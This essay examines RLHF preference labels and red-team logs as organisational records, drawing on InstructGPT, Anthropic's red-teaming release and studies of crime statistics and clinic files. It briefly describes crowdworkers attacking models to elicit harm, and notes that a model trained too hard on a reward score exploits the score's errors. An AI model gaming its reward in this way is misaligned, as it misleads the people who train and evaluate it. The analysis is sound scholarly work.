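# Human feedback datasets as records produced by organisations

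## What preference labels and red-team logs are and how they are used

Human feedback datasets contain people's judgements of AI models' replies, which developers use to train those models further. The people are usually paid. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. This alone does not make it answer requests well or refuse dangerous ones, so people compare its replies, and the developer trains the model to produce replies more like the ones they chose. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

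A preference label records that someone judged one model reply better than another reply to the same prompt. A red-team log records an attempt to make a model misbehave, including the conversation and a rating of the result. The people who compare replies, attack models and rate the results are called annotators. The developer is the company or laboratory that orders the data and trains the model, and it often uses a vendor, a firm that recruits and manages the annotators. Annotators make their judgments by following a guideline, the written instructions for the job.

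Developers treat preference labels as measurements of what people value, and red-team logs as measurements of where a model fails. Both are also paperwork produced through an organisational process.

### One comparison, from prompt to file

The best documented case is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI made from its language model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the process and includes the hiring test, parts of the guideline and screenshots of the form. Few developers have published as much detail since. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, Lambert calls collecting this data one of the most opaque parts of the method.

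Each comparison begins with a prompt. The training set for OpenAI's reward model (the model that learns to score replies) contained 33,207 prompts. Customers typed 26,584 of them into the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models, and annotators wrote the other 6,623. OpenAI removed near-duplicates, limited each user to about 200 prompts and filtered out prompts with personal information. It used no prompts from customers' working products, because consent was easier to get on the Playground. So even before anyone judged a reply, the dataset leaned towards people experimenting on a demonstration page, almost all of them writing in English.

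For each prompt, OpenAI's models generated between four and nine replies. One screenshot shows an annotator assessing summaries of a news article. The annotator scores each summary from 1 to 7 for overall quality and answers yes/no questions about it, such as whether it fails to follow the instruction, contains violent content or gives harmful advice. The annotator then ranks all the summaries from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). OpenAI encouraged ties between replies of similar quality, and annotators could skip unclear prompts.

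A ranking of K replies contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so ranking four to nine replies produces between 6 and 36 preference labels. Labels from the same ranking are not fully independent. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data: it fitted its training examples too closely to do well on new ones. Keeping all the pairs from each prompt together prevented this.

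Which response counted as better depended a good deal on the guidelines given to annotators. While collecting training labels, OpenAI told annotators to prioritise helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The same annotator could therefore rank a useful but risky reply above a safer one in the training data and below it in the evaluations. OpenAI also revised the instructions and changed the fields on the form during the project, so some prompts have no entry in some fields.

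The annotators were about 40 contractors, whom OpenAI found through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the vendor Scale AI. Candidates went through a four-part screening:

- They flagged sensitive text, and OpenAI measured how often they agreed with its researchers' own flags.
- They ranked replies, and OpenAI again measured agreement with the researchers.
- They wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers marked out of 7.
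- They named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

OpenAI used soft cutoffs of 75 percent agreement on the flags and rankings and a score of 6 out of 7 on the written answers, and made the final choice subjectively.

Half of the screening test selects people who already agree with the researchers, but this probably explains little of the annotators' 72.6 percent rate of agreement with one another. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group without screening, who agreed with one another slightly more often, 77.3 percent of the time, and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first group. Because the second group came from the same vendors, the comparison shows only that the results hold for other contractors, and the wider public remains untested.

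After an annotator fills in the form, a reviewer may check, correct or reject the work before it reaches the training file. 科技迷M (2026), in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*, a Chinese-language report on people who work for the vendor Mercor, describes tasks that take hours to complete and then go to other workers for review. The developer also filters the records. In Lambert's account, a smaller contract, worth around $500,000, might run for six weeks with weekly deliveries. The developer and vendor spend the early weeks narrowing down what they want, and the developer can expect to discard a larger share of those early batches.

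### From choices to a score

What survives is a long list of rows, each with a prompt, a winning reply and a losing reply. To turn them into a score, developers use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

A and B are two replies to the same prompt, r(A) and r(B) are the scores that the reward model gives them, exp is the exponential function (the number 2.718… raised to the power in the brackets), and P is the probability that an annotator picks A. If r(A) is 1.5 and r(B) is 0.5, the gap is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and P is 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. Equal scores would give 0.5, and a gap of 2 would give 0.88. P depends only on the gap, so the zero point is arbitrary. OpenAI set it by shifting all scores so that the answers annotators had written themselves averaged zero.

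To fit the reward model, the training program works backward from the known choices to the unknown scores. For each stored label, it computes a penalty, −log P, where P is the probability of the annotator's choice under the current scores. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator picked A and 1.31 if the annotator picked B. The program then adjusts the reward model's internal numbers in small steps to lower the average penalty.

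The formula assumes that each reply has one stable quality, r, and that every label is a noisy measurement of it. This quality does not depend on the annotator, the hour or the edition of the guideline. In *Lecture 8*, the classroom companion to the textbook, Lambert argues that almost none of this holds for real preferences. They drift during and after labelling, depend on how the interface frames the choice, and can be circular on complex questions, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. They also mix several qualities (tone, length, honesty, taste) that the reward model has to reduce to a single number.

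The formula does capture something that annotators share. Ouyang and colleagues split their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the unseen group's choices 69.6 percent of the time, slightly below the 72.4 percent for the groups in their training data.

The formula cannot distinguish between sources of disagreement. Ignoring ties, the 72.6 percent agreement rate could arise if every annotator chose at random on every pair, with odds of about 84 to 16. It could also arise if each annotator were perfectly consistent but the workforce split 84 to 16 on each pair. With one label per pair, the two datasets would look alike, and the formula treats both kinds of disagreement as noise. A bias that moves many annotators in the same direction, such as one caused by a guideline that favours long answers, is more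 serious. It does not average out, and the formula has no separate term for it, so it ends up in r.

In the last step, InstructGPT generated replies to about 31,000 further customer prompts that carried no human labels. The reward model scored each reply, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted InstructGPT towards higher scores, minus a penalty for straying too far from the wording of an earlier version. The penalty is needed because a model trained too hard on a score will start to exploit the score's mistakes. The choices of about 40 people thus influenced the model's answers to prompts for which none of them had compared replies. Annotators preferred the replies of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their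 annotators and researchers.

### What goes into a red-team log

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, released 38,961 attacks on models built by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. The attackers were 324 crowdworkers in the United States, told to "make the AI behave badly" in open-ended conversation. For each attack, a worker wrote a short plan and then talked with a model, usually for up to four turns. At every turn the worker saw two possible replies and chose the more harmful one. At the end the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Anthropic deliberately left "harmful" undefined and relied on the workers to decide what counted.

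One session produced two kinds of record. The turn-by-turn choices are preference labels in reverse, since they mark the more harmful reply. Anthropic used them to train a preference model, its name for a reward model, to predict which reply annotators had found less harmful. It then used the model's scores to rank sixteen generated replies and keep only the two least harmful, and also for reinforcement learning, much as OpenAI did. Ganguli and colleagues used the 0-to-4 ratings instead to measure how well each kind of model withstood attack.

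### What the stored record keeps

Fitting a reward model requires only a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response in each row. Any other information is optional, and much of it is lost. Annotators for Anthropic's early models marked their choices on an eight-point scale, from strong preference for one response to strong preference for the other, but, as Lambert notes, training still reduced these ratings to a binary choice. Ties are also lost, since OpenAI's published formula includes only a preferred and a rejected response. Anthropic's red-team release contains more information than most and comes with a datasheet, a structured description of what the data contain and how Anthropic collected them.

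| Item | A row for fitting a reward model | The release by Ganguli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | Prompt and two replies | Whole conversation and the plan of attack |
| Judgement | Which reply won | Success rating, 0 to 4 |
| Annotator | Not needed | An arbitrary number |
| Time of the judgement | Not needed | No field; the datasheet gives only the overall period |
| Guideline version | Not needed | No field |
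| Pay rule | Not needed | No field, but a marker for the platform, and the two platforms paid differently |
| Reviewer changes | Not needed | No field; other workers added topic tags to a sample of 1,000 |
| Discarded items | Absent | Absent; the datasheet mentions a filter for personal information |

A developer or vendor may hold more in its own systems than the finished file contains. For instance, OpenAI's form displayed the total time spent, and Anthropic kept the raw version of its red-team data. The details missing from the file mostly describe how the organisation worked. A reader can see that reply A was preferred to reply B, but not that a reviewer overturned the original choice or that the guideline had changed the week before.

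### Where the feedback comes from in 2026

People still label data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, states that the company engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", but it gives no quantities. According to Lambert, no one outside the laboratories knows how much of the preference data behind the newest models comes from people and how much from other models.

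Human labels have become less common wherever a program can check the answer, such as whether a mathematical solution is correct or code passes its tests. AI judges, which are models that compare replies using written principles, have replaced some of the other human labels. *Claude models explained*, a blog post by the data vendor Toloka, reports that the principles in Anthropic's constitution, its published account of how Claude should behave, help to generate preference rankings. Teams without the money or contacts for human data often use AI feedback instead.

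Some work, such as a financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy, cannot be checked by a program, and developers do not want to judge it by preference alone. For this work, the industry has turned to rubrics, which are lists of criteria for marking a reply. 科技迷M traces the change to a worry that training on ratings had produced chatbots that were good at sounding clever but not reliable enough to be useful. AI companies have since paid professionals billions of dollars to write down what makes work in their field good.

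Some methods, however, derive rubrics from preference labels rather than replacing the labels. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), a paper on image generation, a model drafts five candidate rubrics for each labelled pair, and a verifier checks whether each rubric supports the choice in the label. An AI judge then uses the rubrics that pass to give rewards. If the original label was wrong, the check is more likely to keep a rubric that justifies the mistake. *C2* (2026) also builds a rubric-based reward model from the same binary preferences that an ordinary reward model would use. Counting only the labels used directly to train reward models would therefore understate how widely preference labels are used.

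The people who do this work have changed as well. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, compared with OpenAI's 40 contractors in 2022. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) finds that they include laid-off corporate staff, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs taking extra hours, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. One of Mercor's workers, whom 科技迷M calls Katya, had lost her content-marketing work to AI. She joined several hundred others who wrote prompts, ideal answers and the criteria that made those answers ideal. Her managers referred to the developer only as "the client" and never told her what the project was for. The project stopped two days after she started. Her next assignment was closer to the old kind of labelling. She read real users' conversations with a chatbot and judged whether it followed instructions and used a suitable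 tone.

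## How sociologists came to read official records as the work of organisations

Complaints about official crime figures are almost as old as the figures. By the end of the nineteenth century, according to the encyclopedia article *Statistics*, critics had pointed out that court and prison statistics left out a "dark figure" of crimes that nobody detected, reported or recorded. They treated the figures as an incomplete count of crime that more careful officials could improve. In the 1960s several American sociologists instead studied record-making itself as an activity with its own causes, which a researcher has to understand before using the numbers for anything else.

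### Rates as the product of agencies

*Una nota sobre los usos de las estadísticas oficiales* (Kitsuse and Cicourel, 1963), the Spanish version of an article from *Social Problems*, starts from the work of Robert Merton. Merton argued that some positions in society put people under more pressure to break rules, so groups in those positions should show higher rates of deviant behaviour. Testing this requires rates, but Merton distrusted the official ones. He argued that agencies sort behaviour into categories that suit their own bookkeeping, so similar acts can end up under different headings, and that layers of error come between what people did and what an official wrote down.

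Kitsuse and Cicourel noticed that these objections are hard to reconcile. Someone who calls the figures unreliable because many offenders escape arrest assumes that catching everyone would give the right number, and so has already accepted the agency's definition of an offence. If that definition is wrong for the purpose, catching everyone would not help. Sociologists, including Merton, went on using the figures after a few conventional words of caution.

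Kitsuse and Cicourel proposed explaining the rates themselves. They distinguished the behaviour-producing processes that lead a person to steal from the rate-producing processes that lead an agency to add one to its count of thefts. Explaining why people steal does not fully explain the theft rate, because the rate also depends on everyone who defines, classifies and records the act, from the neighbourhood gossip to the law-enforcement official. Acts recorded under the same heading may be quite different. Kitsuse and Cicourel point to deals in which officials relabel an offence, and to offenders whom officials know to be guilty but never process.

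The sociologists Kitsuse and Cicourel read rates as signs of what organisations do, but their programme still included the question of what social conditions produce the acts themselves. The course notes *Kitsuse and Cicourel Official Statistics* call this position "mildly radical", which seems fair.

The same reasoning applies to preference labels. Suppose annotators choose the longer reply in 60 percent of pairs. Before concluding that people like long replies, Kitsuse and Cicourel would ask who defined "better", who the annotators were and what the form asked them. Any of these could produce the 60 percent without a general preference for length.

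### Good reasons for bad files

Kitsuse and Cicourel credited the idea of a rate-producing process to the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who encountered the problem himself at the psychiatric outpatient clinic of the University of California, Los Angeles. Garfinkel (2000), in *„Gute“ organisatorische Gründe für „schlechte“ Krankenakten*, the German translation of a chapter from 1967, describes how a team tried to find out how the clinic chose which applicants to treat. The team planned to follow applicants through intake, examination and treatment and count how many dropped out at each step. It had full access to the files and expected closely supervised coders to get the information it needed from them. After a first trial, Garfinkel decided that the job required sociology graduates. He let them infer answers from context and encouraged them to search hard, but they still could not answer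 most of the items on the list.

The coders could read the patient's sex directly from the file in 99.5 percent of the 661 cases, age in 91.2 percent, occupation in 39.0 percent and education in 35.3 percent. Income and place of birth were missing so often that the team dropped them. The file named the clinician at the intake interview in 99.7 percent of cases, but in only 9.6 percent did it show directly whether the conference that decided on admission was planned or improvised. In 19.7 percent of cases, the coders found nothing on why the clinic had turned a patient away, which was close to the study's main question.

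Garfinkel thought carelessness was the least interesting explanation. Other clinics had the same gaps in their records, and the gaps persisted despite efforts to close them. He called them "normal, natural troubles", meaning that they arise because staff follow the clinic's working rules.

Part of the trouble is staff time. Anyone can record a patient's age and sex at a glance, but a job history takes an interview, and every proposal to record more raises the question of how much of a nurse's time it will take. The forms cause trouble too. Garfinkel imagines a clinician who knows a case well enough to see that either answer to a yes-or-no question would mislead. A note in the margin might help, but the same problem comes up on so many items in so many cases that the clinician would have to write notes everywhere. A conscientious clinician may therefore distort the case by doing exactly what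 the form requires. The words on a form can also change their meaning when the clinic changes a procedure, even if the printed text stays the same.

His main explanation is how staff expect a file to be used. He contrasts actuarial and contractual readers. An actuarial reader treats a file like a record of instalment payments, written in standard terms that anyone who has learned the rules will read the same way. A contractual reader uses it to show, if asked, that the clinic and the patient met their obligations to each other. Clinic staff keep files mainly for contractual readers. They cannot know what question will come up, so they collect fragments from which a colleague who knows the patient, the staff and the clinic's habits could later build a defensible account. A late entry may change what an early one meant. That colleague can use the file as it is, but a researcher who tries to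 turn it into a table finds information missing.

Garfinkel expected the reply that clinics keep records for patient care, not research. He fully agreed, because the priority of care over research was part of his argument.

The chapter's counts are better supported than its explanation. Garfinkel did not test the contractual account against the simpler idea that staff write down whatever is easy to record. The simpler idea explains well why staff recorded age and sex, but it is worse at explaining the missing reasons for rejection, because the person who made the decision presumably knew the reason and could have written it in one line.

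A file of preference labels looks like the instalment account in that every row has fixed fields and any program can read it. But each label is also delivered work. An annotator submits it to be paid, and a vendor submits it to fulfil a contract, so both have a reason to make it acceptable to whoever checks it. An acceptable label may or may not accurately record what the annotator thought. Evidence from a 1960s clinic can't show how much acceptability and accuracy differ in feedback work, but it does suggest looking at what the checkers reward before blaming the annotators for being sloppy.

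### What makes an official write a report

A police officer who answers a complaint can write a report or handle the matter informally. *Production of Crime Rates* (Black, 1972; first published in 1970) drew on encounters between police and citizens in the field to study what affects that choice. *Getting the Crime Rate Down* (Seidman and Couzens, 1974) lists the influences Black identified: whether the complainant wants legal action, how close the people involved are to each other, how much deference the complainant shows to the police, and the complainant's social class. None of these is part of the legal definition of theft, so two districts with the same number of thefts could record different rates because their residents talk to officers differently.

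Michael Lipsky, a political scientist, turned observations of this kind into a general account of front-line public work in the 1980 book *Street-Level Bureaucracy*. Police officers, teachers, welfare workers and others who deal with the public face to face have discretion, the room for choice that written rules leave to the person who applies them. They also have more cases than they have time for, and their instructions conflict. They cope by developing routines, such as sorting people into rough types or favouring the cases they can finish easily. Lipsky argued that these routines in effect become the policy, whatever the legislature intended.

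An annotator whose guideline asks for helpful, truthful and harmless replies is in a similar position. When these aims conflict and the guideline is vague about which comes first, the annotator has to decide, and the dataset consists of thousands of such decisions. But Lipsky's workers deal with people who can plead, argue or come back next week, and supervisors rarely watch the encounter, while annotators deal with text on a screen and the software can time them.

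### The realist reply

Many researchers rejected the conclusion that crime statistics measure only the police. *On Exploring the "Dark Figure" of Crime* (Biderman and Reiss, 1967) described an old quarrel between "realists", who wanted data that captured real crime as completely as possible, and "institutionalists", who held that crime had a valid meaning only in terms of society's organised response to it.

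The realists' best argument comes from surveys of victims. People whose television has been stolen know it without help from the police, and they can report it in a survey. The major national study of the 1960s, which Seidman and Couzens cite, indicated that victims never told the police about one-third of robberies and two-thirds of burglaries. These figures are damaging to police statistics, but they also count against the strongest institutionalist view, because the survey found events that the police had played no part in defining or recording.

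A record with large gaps can still be useful. In simplified form:

R = p × E

Here E is the number of events, p is the share of them that gets recorded, and R is the number in the statistics. Suppose a city has 900 burglaries and p is one-third, so the police record 300. If burglaries rise by 20 percent to 1,080 and p stays the same, recorded burglaries also rise by 20 percent, to 360. If burglaries stay at 900 but p rises to one-half, recorded burglaries rise by 50 percent, to 450. The realist can therefore use the statistics to track a trend even when p is low, as long as p stays constant.

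Seidman and Couzens partly accept this. They think most sources of error change slowly enough that short-run trends within one police area are usable, but they make a major exception for administrative procedure. In Chicago, recorded larcenies (thefts without force or fraud) rose from about 10,000 a year to about 30,000 after a reforming police chief, Orlando Wilson, changed the bookkeeping. Comparisons between places are less reliable. A presidential commission found disparities as great as 17 to 1 between Newark and neighbouring Jersey City for certain offences, and thought gaps that large were very unlikely without some difference in reporting.

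Later realists narrowed the claim. In the journal *Criminology* in 1985, Walter Gove, Michael Hughes and Michael Geerken argued from comparisons with victim surveys that most incidents missing from police records are ones that victims and officers regard as minor. On this view, police figures are a reasonable indicator of serious crime, even though the totals are far from complete.

Biderman and Reiss had already given the institutionalists' best answer, which was that a survey is also the work of an organisation, with its own definitions and its own way of processing what people report. A household survey, for instance, cannot interview murder victims. They concluded that researchers should worry less about how much of the dark figure a new method uncovers and more about which parts it tends to uncover.

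For robbery and burglary, it seems much more accurate to say that the records reflect both the events and the agency's work than to say they reflect the agency's work alone. The recorded number depends on both the number of events (E) and the probability that an event is recorded (p), so which of them changed cannot be inferred from the number alone.

This is harder to decide for preference labels, because most of the available evidence comes from inside the organisation. The annotators whom Ouyang and colleagues studied agreed to some extent in their choices, but they also used the same guideline and form. A police force could likewise show that its officers classify thefts consistently without showing how many thefts there were. The nearest equivalent of a victim survey would be to ask people who had never seen the guideline to judge the same replies.

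### From an event to a statistic in seven stages

Seidman and Couzens were interested in what happens to crime figures once politicians start using them to judge the police. To locate the places where error can enter, they split the production of a crime statistic into seven stages:

1. An event occurs that someone could interpret as a crime.
2. Someone, perhaps the victim, observes it or its consequences.
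3. The observer notifies the police.
4. The police decide whether to treat it as a crime and how to describe it.
5. Sometimes another level of the police hierarchy reviews the description.
6. The police choose a category from the FBI's national reporting scheme, whose definitions often differ from those in state law.
7. The authorities publish the figures.

Ideally, all the variation in the published numbers would come from stage 1, but every other stage can add its own. At stage 3, for example, a rise in recorded crime can lead to alarmed press coverage, which makes people more willing to report crimes and so raises recorded crime again.

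The police have considerable discretion in stages 4 to 6. At the time, the FBI publicised an index of seven crimes, which included a larceny only if the stolen property was worth at least $50. An officer could keep a theft out of the index by valuing a stolen bicycle at $49. Seidman and Couzens later looked for this practice in Washington's figures. An officer could also record a burglary as vandalism, or ignore the break-in and record a larceny, which would count in the index only if the property was valued at $50 or more.

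Police have less room in how they record a robbery because the victim was there and may care how they describe it, but this protection sometimes fails. A newspaper reported that Baltimore police had recorded one incident as a simple larceny and the victim as uninjured. The victim, a 61-year-old man, said that the robber had punched him repeatedly in the face and that he was wearing a bloodstained bandage when the officer interviewed him.

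Seidman and Couzens saw such downgrading as a clear case of reactivity, in which a measure changes because it is used to judge the people who produce it. They qualified this with "should this practice actually occur", since ordinary error can produce the same misclassifications.

The stages apply to feedback data with some adjustment. The right-hand columns below adapt them to the procedures of Ouyang and colleagues and of Ganguli and colleagues, and to the review step common in vendors' work.

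| Stage | Crime statistic | Preference label | Red-team log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Event | Something happens that could count as a crime | A model gives two replies, one of which could count as better | A model gives a reply that could count as harmful |
| 2. Observation | A victim or bystander notices | The developer selects the pair, and an annotator reads closely enough to see the difference | The attacker recognises the harm |
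| 3. Notification | The observer calls the police | The annotator submits a judgement instead of skipping the prompt | The attacker submits the conversation |
| 4. Description | An officer decides whether it was a crime, and which | The annotator ranks the replies under the guideline | The attacker picks the more harmful reply at each turn and rates the attack's success |
| 5. Review | A superior may change the description | A reviewer may correct or reject the choice | A reviewer may change the rating or reject the log |
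| 6. Official category | The police fit the case to an FBI category | The developer reduces the answer to a winner and a loser | The developer sorts the log by type of harm or turns its choices into preference labels |
| 7. Release | The authorities publish the figures | The row enters the training file | The log enters the training file or a published measure of failures |

The chain helps to distinguish changes that are easy to confuse. OpenAI switched priorities between training labels and evaluations, a change that belongs to stage 4 because it could reverse a label even when the replies stayed the same. Anthropic reduced its eight-point scale at stage 6, so a weak preference counted as much as a strong one. The FBI's index had a cruder form of the same flaw, since it added up raw totals and counted a murder the same as a theft of $50.

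Losses at stages 2 and 3 differ between the two fields. The police have no list of unreported burglaries, but a developer can have a list of every reply its model generated for labelling, and so can count the pairs that nobody judged and the prompts that annotators skipped. Red-team logs are closer to the police case, because a failure that nobody thought to provoke leaves no text. Even when the text survives, the failure may never receive a high rating, for example if an attacker asks about a medicine and does not realise that the dose in the reply is dangerous.

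The stages also involve fewer people. A robbery report involves at least a victim and an officer, who can contradict each other. The customer who typed a prompt into OpenAI's Playground did not help rank the replies and could not dispute the ranking. In the project by Ganguli and colleagues, the attackers graded their own attacks, so there was no victim to challenge a mistaken grade. Review at stage 5 could supply a second account, but developers have published little about how often reviewers change anything, so it is hard to say whether this stage removes errors or adds them.

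### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

An officer writes up a burglary after it has happened, so anyone who audits the report later is mostly auditing a description. If the officer never mentioned the forced window, the auditor cannot learn about it from the file. By contrast, if the developer kept the two replies behind a preference label, an auditor can show them word for word to a new judge without relying on the first annotator's account. This is a large advantage over crime records, and it makes several kinds of error (haste, misreading, a slip of the mouse) much easier to find.

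Rating stored replies again only partly repeats the original judgement. The replies survive, but the edition of the guideline, the other replies in the ranking and the time the annotator had are known only if someone recorded them. A judge using this year's guideline can contradict last year's label even if the judge and the original annotator both followed their instructions correctly. Some replies also become outdated, since an answer about who holds an office may have been true at the time. With a red-team log, an auditor can rate the stored conversation again, but finding out whether the attack still works requires the model, which the developer may have changed or withdrawn.

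The other big difference is whether the record describes something that exists independently of it. In *Records as Phenomena*, a study of medical records, Raffel writes that ordinary record-keeping assumes the event should produce the record, and the record and its author should not produce the event. Police reports meet this condition fairly well, because somebody either entered the house or didn't, regardless of what the police write. Whether the entry was a burglary is less clear, because that depends on what the intruder meant to do. The FBI allowed the police to score a break-in as something else if their investigation "clearly establishes" another purpose, but gave no criteria for deciding when it did.

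A preference between two poems may not exist until someone compares them, in which case the person who records the preference also produces it. *The Multiple Bodies of the Medical Record* (Berg and Bowker, 1996) describes a milder version of this on a Dutch cancer ward. Nurses took the patient's temperature every eight hours to fill in a chart, and doctors ordered antibiotics when the curve peaked. The record shaped the life it described, because the measuring routine came to determine even when the patient slept. But a fever exists without a chart, whereas an annotator who has to score five summaries from 1 to 7 may have had no opinion about the middle three until they had to score them.

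Some labels concern matters of fact. One reply may get a sum right and the other get it wrong, and a red-team reply may contain a working password or a useless one. Many pairs involve both fact and taste, as when a correct but curt answer is paired with a friendly one that contains a mistake. The comparison with crime records works best where there is a fact to find and gets weaker as the judgement becomes one of taste.

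An auditor therefore has to decide in advance what would count as an error. If an answer can be checked, a label can be factually wrong. For other answers, the auditor might ask whether the annotator applied the guideline as a trained assessor would have, whether the same annotator would choose the same reply next week, or whether the people who will use the model would agree. These questions can have different answers for the same label. For example, an annotator may follow a guideline perfectly and choose a reply that most users dislike. And if two annotators disagree about a poem after both have followed the guideline, there is no mistake for an auditor to find.

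Biderman and Reiss's point about surveys also applies to re-judging, because some organisation also hired and trained the second judge and supplied the form. A disagreement between the two judgements shows that the process affects the outcome, but not which judgement to keep.

Another difference, which gets too little attention, is that annotators and attackers work for the developer, directly or through a vendor, whereas burglars do not work for the police. Most of the events that annotators and attackers record happen only because the developer ordered the records. The number of attacks in the release by Ganguli and colleagues therefore reflects how many Anthropic commissioned and kept, not how often an ordinary user would meet a harmful reply. Control over the events also allows a test that criminologists would struggle to run on a police force, because they would have to stage a burglary.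 An auditor can add a pair with a known answer, or a conversation with a known failure, to the annotators' queue and track what each stage does to it.

### What dataset makers told interviewers

Researchers have begun to study machine-learning datasets as products of organisations, but mostly not human feedback datasets. For *The social construction of datasets* (2024), Orr and Crawford interviewed 18 people who had built some of the field's most cited datasets, usually for about an hour each, between July and September 2022. The datasets included huge collections of web text and images, film ratings, and test sets for language models, but no preference labels for chatbots and no red-team logs. Most of the interviewees worked at universities or non-profit organisations, because company employees were generally reluctant to talk. The interviews are evidence about the pressures on people who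 design datasets, but only indirect evidence about annotators working under a vendor's contract.

Garfinkel would have recognised those pressures. The makers of IKEA Assembly wanted a balance of men and women but ended up with too many men, because they were short of time and money and did not want to discard any of the data they had. The makers of TweetEval did not check for certain biases in its component datasets because other researchers had already published most of those datasets. One interviewee gave a good organisational reason for papers to say so little about a dataset's weaknesses: reviewers copy the section on limitations into their reasons for rejection.

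The clearest parallel with Kitsuse and Cicourel comes from C4, a large body of web text that a team at Google prepared for training language models. The team wanted to remove pornography without having to define it, so it used a public list of "dirty, naughty, obscene" words unchanged, reasoning that any edit would introduce its own beliefs about what was bad. The filter therefore reflected the beliefs of whoever had compiled the list. Orr and Crawford report that it disproportionately removed health information for gay and transgender readers and text in marginalised dialects of English. One of C4's creators called the filter "very poor and boneheaded" for the purpose, but the team had accepted it because sex hardly comes up in the standard tests of language models.

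It was hard to establish who was responsible for such choices. Interviewees often pointed to their legal departments or to the people who later used the data, although some admitted that they had made the decisions themselves. A C4 creator recalled that none of the team's nine members was "the dataset person". The C4 interviews also included the remark that, at some point, a dataset becomes too large to audit by hand.

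## Instructions, categories and answer forms

A police officer or an annotator can record only what the form allows, and usually somebody else designed the form. The FBI's crime index, for instance, had no category for embezzlement. Seidman and Couzens pointed out that the index could include a colleague's theft of $50 from a desk but not the embezzlement of a million dollars from the company.

How police count cases within a category also matters. In Chicago, recorded larcenies tripled after Orlando Wilson changed the bookkeeping. If the real number of thefts stayed the same, the police had previously recorded at most a third of them. Chamlin and Kennedy (1991), in *Impact of the Wilson Administration on Economic Crime Rates*, controlled for several changes in the city itself and found that recorded robbery, burglary, auto theft, grand larceny and petty larceny had still risen significantly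 under Wilson. This makes the new management a more likely cause, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the bookkeeping from that of Wilson's other reforms.

Most changes of this kind are less dramatic. Seidman and Couzens mention new incident forms, revised guidelines for a single offence and different training courses. Police departments announced some of these changes and vigorously denied others.

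### What a forced choice leaves out

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, the best-known public collection of preference labels. Workers talked with a model and saw two replies at each turn. For the helpfulness part, they asked for assistance and chose the more helpful and honest reply. The harmlessness part worked like the red-team sessions of Ganguli and colleagues. Workers chose the more harmful reply, and the dataset lists the other one as preferred.

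The workers could not record that both replies were bad. If both explained how to rob a bank, the dataset still recorded one as the preferred, "harmless" reply. The Bradley–Terry formula cannot recover this information, because it uses only the gap between two scores. Two good replies with scores of 4 and 3 give the same probability that the first is preferred as two bad replies with scores of −3 and −4.

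A forced choice also produces a label when the annotator has no preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives the example of annotators who must rate generic greetings despite having no real reason to prefer one to another. It cites a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart. But it accepts that comparing two concrete replies can be easier than answering an abstract question, and that many preference labels probably reflect stable views.

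A form also loses information when it combines several qualities into one overall verdict. Suppose reply A is 2 points more helpful than reply B but 1 point less truthful. An annotator who gives helpfulness a weight of 0.4 and truthfulness 0.6 will choose A, because 0.4 × 2 is more than 0.6 × 1. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the annotator will choose B. The two annotators agree on how helpful and truthful each reply is, but their labels contradict each other, and neither label records the weights.

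Changing the question can even reverse which response is preferred. Bai and colleagues found that preference models trained mainly on one part of the dataset did much worse than chance on the other. Models trained on both parts learned to apply both standards, probably because attacks look different from ordinary requests, so the prompt indicates which standard applies.

When a guideline changes halfway through a project, the prompts may not show it. Suppose 80 percent of annotators choose a frank answer over a cautious one while the guideline puts helpfulness first, and only 20 percent do so after it puts harmlessness first. If the developer pools equal numbers of labels from the two periods, the frank answer wins half the time and the reward model scores the two answers equally. With labels from only one period, the model would have scored the answers about 1.4 points apart, favouring the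 frank answer under the first guideline and the cautious one under the second. Unless the developer stored the guideline version with the labels, an analyst would have to infer the change from a sudden shift in annotators' choices.

Bai and colleagues pooled labels from three batches of comparisons, and for the last batch they updated the models roughly every week. A response preferred in that batch had probably been compared with a better alternative than one preferred in the first batch, although both received the same label.

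### An audit of the word "harmful"

Bai and colleagues mostly let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. They were testing a training method and did not want to prescribe what the words meant. They also thought human feedback was most useful where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to write down as rules.

*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024) examined the resulting dataset, which developers had by then used to train more than 200 models. The workers' attacks covered racist language, theft, privacy and harmful pranks, among other topics. Some workers asked about violent crimes, while one asked what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup. The dataset has no field for severity, so both kinds of attack count equally.

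The auditors read 400 conversations to develop a set of categories, then coded a random tenth of the roughly 42,000 conversations with a preferred "harmless" reply. They left the workers' idea of harm alone and looked at what the model had done:

- In 11.8 percent, the reply was acceptable. The model refused for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful.
- In 44.5 percent, it was unhelpful. The model wrote nonsense, repeated the question or failed to understand it.
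- In 43.7 percent, it was harmful. The model answered the attack or expressed a harmful opinion about a minority, and presumably won only because the other reply was worse.

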